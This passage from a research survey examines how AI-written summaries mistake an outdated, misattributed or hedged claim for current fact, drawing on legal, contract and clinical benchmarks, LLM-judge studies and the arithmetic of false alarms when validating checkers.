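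In one error, the model concluded that a court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only corrected a claimant who read too much into the case. Other disagreements between the model and the reference labels were matters of opinion. In one, a court complained that an earlier rule led to unfair results and then refused to follow it. The model answered "criticized" and the reference label was "not followed", but a lawyer could defend either.

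Every citation had already been flagged as negative by a commercial service, so the neutral examples are ones that had been flagged wrongly. The results therefore do not show how many false alarms a model would raise among ordinary citations, most of which are presumably harmless. The paper also describes the input as selected paragraphs in one place and as the full opinion in another, so it is unclear how hard the reading task was.

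### Contracts and their amendments

Contracts go out of date in a similar way, but the parties make the changes themselves. Contract abstraction reduces a contract and its amendments to a table of key terms, such as the rent, the end date and the notice period, so a company with hundreds of leases can look up a term without rereading the documents. This constructed lease has two amendments.

| Document | Relevant text |
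|---|---|
| Lease, March 2021 | 4.1 The monthly rent is £5,000. |
| First amendment, November 2023 | From 1 January 2024, replace "£5,000" in clause 4.1 with "£5,600". |
| Second amendment, May 2025 | From 1 July 2025, the tenant also rents the store room and pays £6,300 a month in total. |

In 2026 a model produces the entry "Monthly rent: £5,000 (clause 4.1)". The figure and clause number match the lease, and a source link would open the correct page, but the tenant has not paid that rent since 2023.

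The remedy is to apply the amendments before extracting anything:

1. Collect the lease and every signed amendment, and sort them by the date on which each takes effect.
2. Turn each amendment into instructions that state which clause changes, how, and from when.
3. Carry out the instructions in order, and keep each earlier version with its dates.
4. Extract the key terms from the version that applies on the date in question.
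5. Link each term to the original clause and to the amendment that last changed it.

This produces a rent of £5,000 until the end of 2023, £5,600 until 30 June 2025 and £6,300 after that.

The second step is the hardest. The second amendment never mentions clause 4.1, so a program that only looked for clause numbers would stop at £5,600. An amendment can also change the rent without mentioning rent. Suppose the lease had set the rent at £20 a year for each square foot of "the premises", and an amendment enlarged the premises from 3,000 to 3,600 square feet. The annual rent would rise from £60,000 to £72,000, although the rent clause stayed the same. Other amendments take effect only if something happens, such as the landlord finishing building work, and the documents may not show whether it did. If an amendment is missing from the file, the procedure gives an outdated answer that looks complete.

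None of the legal tests above measured how often AI-written abstracts give a term that an amendment has replaced. Magesh and colleagues left contract analysis to future research, noting that standards for evaluating it were still changing. The case for applying amendments first therefore rests on how contracts work, not on a measured error rate. Researchers should be able to measure that rate fairly easily by writing leases with known amendments, asking for the rent on several dates and counting how often the answer is right for each date.

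### Statements that lawyers have labelled

For court judgments, some researchers have prepared statements with known errors and asked models to find them. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model must accept or reject each of 1,414 statements, including summaries, based on Korean judgments. One annotator wrote the statements, three attorneys reviewed them independently, and the group dropped any it could not agree on.

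GPT-5.4 did best of 13 models, with an average F1 of 83.5%. It scored 93.3% on statements designed to test for invented content, but only 53.3% where the fault was a missing legal point. Many of the 13 models were small, and most of them had the same weakness.

None of the eight error categories in *TriBench-Ko* specifically covers wrong attribution or outdated law, but such errors appear under other headings. In one case, South Korea's Supreme Court found that a mortgage contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. A false summary, filed under hallucination, described the Supreme Court as affirming the lower court. The model A.X-3.1-Light accepted this summary, which *TriBench-Ko* presents as a typical failure. But the model answered "yes" to practically every statement in the benchmark,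 so its answer here reveals little about why a model might confuse two courts.

Another category is more closely related to whose view a summary gives. Models judged the same statement twice, once with a neutral question and once with a leading one, which might suggest that the lower court's ruling was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% and the average model 64.5%. A lawyer who hopes that a losing argument won could unintentionally ask such a leading question.

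### Altered holdings in real briefs

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs (lawyers' written arguments to a court) and planted errors in half of them. The briefs were filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had modern chatbots. To alter a holding, a language model found the sentence that stated what a cited case had decided and changed its meaning. One brief stated that members of the US Parole Commission can face civil rights claims when they act under a particular law about Washington, D.C. The altered version replaced that law with the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A second expert checked 40 of these labels and agreed with 95% of them.

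The collection also includes 300 statements in which language models tried to give a real case's main holding. Only 42 were correct, so most of the misrepresented holdings in the collection are model errors rather than planted ones.

The checkers were AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table gives each agent's recall on the 390 excerpts in the test set.

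| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name that belongs to another citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 found more errors of every type, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. As a result, Claude Code had the higher F1 score, 68.8% to 55.0%. Someone who wanted to catch as many false holdings as possible might still choose GPT-5 and accept that about three in five flags would be wrong.

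Many false alarms came from correct citations that CourtListener could not find, often because they used a commercial database's numbering. The test set contained 132 of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The better agents looked for the case elsewhere before deciding. Page numbers were also hard to check because free copies of opinions often lack them.

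Altering a holding changes the content of a claim, so these results do not directly measure status or attribution errors. A closer test would keep the content and change only "the landlord argues" to "the court held". The agents also could not have relied on CourtListener to check whether a case was still in force, because it does not record this. A brief that cited an overruled case with the right name, page and quotation could pass every check in the benchmark.

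### Whether an authority supports the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a test that would cover those gaps. They argue that researchers should judge a legal claim by its "warrant", meaning whether the law licenses someone to make it. Warrant is a relation W(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* (such as a case or statute) and a context *k*, which includes the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The claim has warrant if the authority

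- exists,
- supports the claim,
- applies in that context,
- is current on the date in question, and
- has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent does not appear as a binding ruling.

Here is how the test would treat three claims about the constructed landlord case if someone made them in 2026 and cited the 2019 judgment.

| Claim | Does the judgment support it? | Is it current? | Warrant |
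|---|---|---|---|
| The court held that seven days' notice is enough. | No, the landlord argued this | – | No |
| Landlords must give 14 days' notice. | Yes | No, a higher court overruled it in 2024 | No |
| In 2019 the court held that landlords must give 14 days' notice. | Yes | Yes, as a statement about 2019 | Yes |

The paper's main example is a rule that is real and current but does not fit the facts. Someone who lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The 30-day rule exists and is about appeals, so the citation would pass a check of whether it is real and on topic. But another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

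For each claim, a reviewer would record the context and choose one of seven labels for the support, such as "direct", "partial", "contradiction" or "unsettled". The approach resembles the clinical labels for past and suspected illnesses, but it also covers which court's law applies. A separate score covers how the system responded, because a system that refuses every question would otherwise look perfect. Errors also count for more if they could do more harm:

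weighted error = total weight of unsupported claims / total weight of all claims

Suppose an answer makes three claims, and its only error is a wrong deadline. Without weights, the error rate is 1/3, or 33%. If the deadline has a weight of 3 and the other claims have a weight of 1 each, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

Taranukhin and Shwartz answer several objections. They cite the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in tools that use legal databases to show that these databases don't already solve the problem. They also argue that the "unsettled" label allows for disagreement among lawyers about what the law is, and that a system should lose credit for presenting a disputed point as settled. The amount of expert work required is a harder objection to dismiss. They estimate 125 to 250 hours for a first set of 250 questions in a narrow area of law, and concede that difficult questions could take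 longer.

The evidence so far is thin. It comes from six questions with three answers each, all written by hand, which gave 18 answers and 42 pairs of claims and authorities. No AI system took part. The faulty answers were designed to cite real sources on the right topic, so simple citation checks were certain to miss the errors. The exercise shows that someone can apply the labels, but not how often real systems would fail or whether two lawyers would choose the same labels.

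Automating this test would raise the same difficulties as the earlier tests. The automated test would need a record of how later courts have treated each case, which commercial citators sell and CourtListener lacks. A language model could try to build that record, but the best model that Demir and Canbaz tested missed nine of 30 invalidated cases. Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm any label a model proposes for a high-risk claim.

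They also accept that summaries may need a lighter version of the approach. A summary of one judgment must always keep the parties' arguments separate from the court's holding, but it needs a search of later cases only if it presents the holding as current law. As a next step, they suggest a trial of 20 to 50 questions, with answers from several real systems and two reviewers for each answer. They write that the case for the approach would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed the verdicts of existing measures.

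## How far automated judges and human reviewers can be trusted

All the methods described so far depend on a verdict from a language model or a person. Researchers usually test a model's verdicts by comparing them with people's. This works only if the people apply the intended standard, and there is evidence that they often don't.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to ask it whether a summary is faithful to its source. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) replaced this question with 30 narrower ones, in five groups of six. A language model wrote them from a description of the task, and one group is about certainty. Several of the questions apply to the help desk summary.

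| What the question asks | Error it should expose |
|---|---|
| Does the summary credit a claim to someone the source doesn't credit with it? | Lena's suggestion credited to Tom |
| Does it report something planned or proposed as having happened? | The postponed decision reported as made |
| Does it leave out hedges such as "may"? | Tom's missing "probably" |
| Does it leave out an important condition or limitation? | Tom's remark that he hasn't seen the costs |

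None of the 30 questions is specifically about whether a summary presents a past condition as current, so a summary that presents last year's nine days as current might still pass. Two of the questions are identical.

The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores in each of five groups, and a small neural network turns the averages into a verdict. The network learns from human-labelled English texts, then classifies texts in other languages. The table gives the average balanced accuracy for answers to questions (four languages) and for news summaries (eight languages).

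| Method | Qwen3 235B: answers | Qwen3 235B: summaries | GPT-OSS 120B: answers | GPT-OSS 120B: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad question | 76.7% | 70.1% | 80.9% | 74.5% |
| Narrow questions, final verdict by the judge | 77.2% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Narrow questions, final verdict by the trained network | 81.6% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 74.8% |

Narrow questions brought Qwen closer to people's judgments of summaries even without the trained network. For answers, nearly all the gain came from the training. GPT-OSS 120B gained almost nothing from narrow questions, perhaps because it already did better than Qwen with the broad question. So narrow questions can help a judge that handles the broad question poorly.

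The human labels give only an overall verdict on each text, so these results don't show how well the judge answered any one question. Averaging the answers can also hide a low score on the question that matters, as it does with sentence scores. Reading the answers separately is therefore a better way to look for status errors.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) have the judge name the type of each error. Their list for financial summaries has ten types, including "temporal confusion" (wrong order or dates), "omission of qualifiers" (a tentative claim becomes definite) and "entity swap" (a fact goes to the wrong company or person). For each type, a language model wrote fictional financial texts in which that error would be easy to make. Texts for temporal confusion present events out of order and mix planned, postponed and completed actions. Texts for omission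 of qualifiers contain at least four important hedged claims, so that changing "may acquire" to "will acquire" would matter.

The judge, GPT-4.1, receives the text, a list of its key facts, the summary and the ten definitions. It must quote each faulty claim and explain the error, which gives a reviewer something specific to check. It judges every summary twice, and an error counts if either run finds it. This should catch more errors, but it also adds false alarms. If each run wrongly flagged 5% of correct summaries and the runs were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Because the labels come from GPT-4.1 rather than people, they can't show whether the ten types improve agreement with human reviewers.

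The same study gives a reason not to rely on the simpler check of generating a summary several times and looking for disagreement. That check misses a hedge that the model drops every time. In 99% of the faulty financial cases, the ten versions were so similar in meaning that a program put them all in one group.

### A blind spot behind matching totals

In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers in unusual detail. Their system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to split a hospital discharge summary into short events, date each event, and write a chronological summary. They tested it on 52 notes from a Boston hospital, which yielded 15,891 events. All the patients had at least one diagnosed mental disorder.

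Each event gets one of four time labels:

- *Exact*, if the event's own text contains a date.
- *Approximate*, if the date follows from something else, such as the admission date.
- *Before admission*, for undated earlier events and for lasting facts such as a patient's sex or long-term medication.
- *Indeterminate*, if nothing in the note settles the timing.

Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every event, whether or not the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had flagged it. They found 608 errors in the time labels, and the judge found 602.

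The totals are nearly equal but come from different errors. The system put dates on 175 items that belonged under "before admission". Of these, 151 were medicines the patient already took and 24 were facts such as age or sex. The judge missed 169 of these errors (96.6%).

Suppose a patient who has taken lithium for years enters hospital on 6 January. If the timeline dates "the patient takes lithium" to 6 January, the patient and drug are correct, but a long-standing treatment seems to have begun with the admission. This is a status error, and it could mislead a doctor who wants to know what changed during the stay.

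The judge also flagged 200 errors that the annotators did not. Eighty concerned date ranges and 56 concerned dates that it considered too imprecise. These extra flags made up for the missed errors in the total:

judge's total = human total − missed errors + extra flags

602 = 608 − 206 + 200

The figure of 206 is calculated from the other three. The judge caught 6 of 175 errors of one type, but roughly nine in ten of all other time errors. That one type therefore made up about four fifths of the errors it missed. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the judge could replace the annotators.

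The judge's answer is partly defensible, because the patient was taking lithium on 6 January, but the judge's instructions put undated long-term states and personal details under "before admission". This mistake recurs whenever a note lists home medicines, so it would not tend to even out over many notes as random mistakes would. It could also distort comparisons between systems. The same judge had helped to choose Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11 candidates, and it would have given little credit to a model for labelling home medicines correctly.

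### Why high agreement can mean little

Only 3.96% of the events contained an error, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 96% of the time. Some measures of agreement give this useless judge nearly the same score as a real one. The next table compares the published figures with those for this hypothetical judge.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge that approves everything |
|---|---|---|
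| Agreement on correct events | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.655 | 0 |
| Agreement on errors | 0.669 | 0 |

AC1, like kappa, corrects for chance, but it stays high when one answer is much more common than the other. AC1 alone would therefore make almost any lenient judge look excellent. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues report all four measures and note that agreement is much lower on errors.

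Their instructions also have separate codes for lost uncertainty, lost conditions and findings attributed to another person, much as the clinical labels do. But only 21 errors in the whole set concerned anything other than time, too few to show how well the judge detects each kind.

The judge had the opposite problem with the written summaries, where human reviewers upheld only 39 of its 262 flags (15%). One summary had 100 flags, of which five were right. The judge was more useful for deciding which summaries to read first, since it largely agreed with the reviewers on whether a summary contained any error (kappa 0.77). However, the reviewers at this stage worked from the judge's list and struck out its mistakes. This measures false alarms well but gives reviewers little chance of noticing a type of error that the judge never lists.

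### People often judge the overall impression

A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support in the source, but many benchmarks ask people to give the whole summary a single label. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether such labels follow that definition.

The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so five open language models judged each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). A program then calculated the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence scores. The minimum treats a summary as unfaithful if any sentence is, while the mean gives credit for the sentences judged faithful.

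The table shows how closely each version matched the human labels, using Qwen3 32B, the most accurate of the five models. It also covers summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which every model flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, a reviewer checked the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries that all five models questioned | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
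|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Some of the differences are small, and model errors could explain the pattern. One mistake can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but shifts the mean only a little, so an unreliable model would also make the mean look better. To test this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' answers. The models' error rates were about 10% to 29%, depending on the model and benchmark, which was too low to explain the pattern.

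The confirmed errors are more direct evidence, although they come from a small sample. They include overstatements and claims credited to the wrong source. Some, especially in HaluEval, are only leftover website text.

This habit of averaging is a particular problem for status and attribution errors, which often consist of one wrong word in an otherwise accurate summary. If an annotator approves the summary anyway, a checker that finds the error loses points. Zhang, Feng and Zhou warn that the checker that agrees best with such labels may not be the strictest. Asking annotators about each sentence helps but may not be enough, because when Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the test on two datasets with human labels for sentences, they found the same pattern for the smaller claims within a sentence.

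### When a label depends on the reading

Sometimes reviewers disagree because a sentence has more than one reasonable meaning. One summary reported that Angela Merkel had spoken "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump had commented on both, or that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit itself. The article supports only the second reading, so the summary contains an attribution error only if it is read the first way.

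*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third label, "ambiguous", for sentences that are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. Professional linguists labelled 770 sentences from summaries of city council meetings, and 131 of them (17%) are labelled ambiguous in the final data. About a third of these are ambiguous because of context, for example when the summary takes a correct statement out of its setting. A hypothetical reported without its "if" might belong in this group, unless the summary clearly presents it as fact.

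The linguists found it hard even to agree on which sentences were ambiguous. Their kappa was about 0.40 at first and about 0.73 after two experts had reviewed every case. Still, when Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, every automated judging method they tested agreed better with the human labels.

The label "ambiguous" could also excuse real errors. In another of their examples, an article reported good evidence that medical cannabis relieves chronic pain and some other problems, but little or none that it helps with depression, headaches or epilepsy. The summary stated that there was "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". They classify this as ambiguous, but a reviewer could call it an error because the summary left out that this applied only to certain conditions. Reviewers could use "ambiguous" only when they can write down both readings and show that the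 source supports one of them.

Full agreement among annotators doesn't settle such cases either. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) re-examines labels in FaithBench, a collection of AI summaries checked by people. One article described a shortlist from the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary called it the 2014 shortlist. All the annotators marked this as consistent, although the passage didn't give the year and a reader would need outside knowledge to work it out. In another case, Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". All the annotators objected. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats their label as a mistake because "its" is open to interpretation, but the annotators' reading, that Turkey meant its own airspace, seems more natural.

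Koupaee and colleagues also used disagreement to improve the judge. They told two of four Llama 3 70B agents to start from the view that a summary was faithful and the other two to start from the view that it was not, then had them debate. On the council meetings, balanced accuracy was 68.2% for a single judge, 69.1% for a debate without assigned views, and 75.1% for a debate with them. The agents caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

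### When most statements are right

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong. Suppose also that a checker catches 81% of the errors, the same recall as MARC in its test on meeting answers, and flags 5% of the correct statements.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 40.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Correct statements | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
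| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

precision = 40.5 / 88 = 46%

Fewer than half the alarms are right, even though the checker catches four fifths of the errors and passes 95% of the correct statements.

The same checker looks very different on other material.

| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 500 | 94% |

Tests often contain as many faulty examples as correct ones, as in the last row. A developer who measured 94% precision in such a test could find that most alarms were false in daily use.

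The checker can still save a lot of work. A reviewer would read 88 statements instead of 1,000, correct about 40 errors and leave 9 or 10, which lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1%. But this is much less reassuring if the remaining errors are all of one kind. If ten of the 50 errors were outdated facts and the checker missed all ten but caught the other 40, its recall would be 80%, almost the same as before, yet every outdated fact would stay in the summaries.

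### What source links add

A reviewer who receives 88 flagged statements has to compare each one with the source, and source links save them from searching for the relevant passages. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested such links for analysts who must know the source of anything they report. A program matched each summary sentence with similar sentences in the source, and people judged whether these supported or contradicted it. The study dates from 2023 and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its findings about reviewers and links don't depend much on the model.

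Links to source sentences can help reviewers catch a status error. In one cybersecurity summary, the model changed a "likely" network breach to a "highly likely" one. Both the general analysts and the security experts noticed the change when they had the source sentence in front of them.

In sets of news articles about the same event, some links also led to sentences that contradicted the summary because they described a period when the facts were different. Linking to three sentences instead of one gave better support overall, but the extra sentences were sometimes only loosely related.

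Three analysts who reviewed the same cybersecurity summaries disagreed widely. One marked 16 contradictions, one marked three and one marked none. Links make the evidence easier to look at, but reviewers still need a shared rule for what counts as a contradiction.

A link to a genuine passage can even make an error more convincing. The constructed cases below show what a reviewer would need besides the linked words.

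| Summary | Linked passage | What the reviewer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom suggested moving the night shift. | "We could move the night shift to Leeds." | The speaker's name, and the recording if that name might be wrong |
| The launch is on 4 May. | Page 2: "The launch is on 4 May." | Page 9, which moves the launch to June |
| The team decided to move the night shift. | Lena's suggestion | The lines after it, in which nobody accepts the idea |
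| The patient has asthma. | "Asthma, gout" | The heading "Past problems" |

A reviewer who sees only the linked passage could approve all four statements.

Showing reviewers the surrounding text helps if they are allowed to use it. In one task set by B and colleagues, reviewers saw the sentences before and after the linked one but had to judge by the linked sentence alone. That is a sensible way to test a linking program, but for finding attribution errors, the speaker's name and the date should count as part of the passage. Reviewers would still miss a correction several pages later, so a tool would also have to search for later statements about the same subject.

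### How to validate a checker

A test with planted errors can cover each type separately. The tester takes statements that people have confirmed as correct and changes only their status, speaker or subject.

| Type | Correct statement | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Last year a ticket took nine days. | A ticket takes nine days. |
| Certainty | Tom thinks the move would probably save money. | Tom thinks the move would save money. |
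| Decision | The team will decide in March. | The team has decided. |
| Speaker | Lena suggested the move. | Tom suggested the move. |
| Subject | The patient's wife had a transplant. | The patient had a transplant. |
| Replaced information | The launch is in June. | The launch is on 4 May. |

The test should also include the unaltered statements and some harmless rewordings, to measure false alarms. The planted-error tests described earlier cover parts of this list. The test for MARC included wrong speakers but no removed hedges, the test for legal briefs altered what a court had decided, and MontageLie altered the order of events.

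Reviewers should also test a checker on ordinary summaries, where errors may be harder to spot. They should check a random sample statement by statement, without seeing the checker's flags, and should be able to mark a statement as ambiguous. At least two reviewers should work independently, then discuss their disagreements. The event-by-event review in *CliniCIRCA* comes close to this. Its annotators found the home medicines because they also examined everything the judge had passed.

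If one type of error affects 1% of statements, reviewers must read a random sample of about 2,000 statements to find 20 examples. A checker that catches 16 of those 20 has a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Planting errors is an easier way to get 200 examples of each type. Reviewers still need the random sample to estimate how common each type is, which helps predict how many of the checker's alarms will be correct.

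The results should then list, for each type, the number of errors, the share the checker caught and the number of false alarms. For the time labels in *CliniCIRCA*, one row would read "home medicines and personal details dated to the admission: 175 errors, 6 caught".
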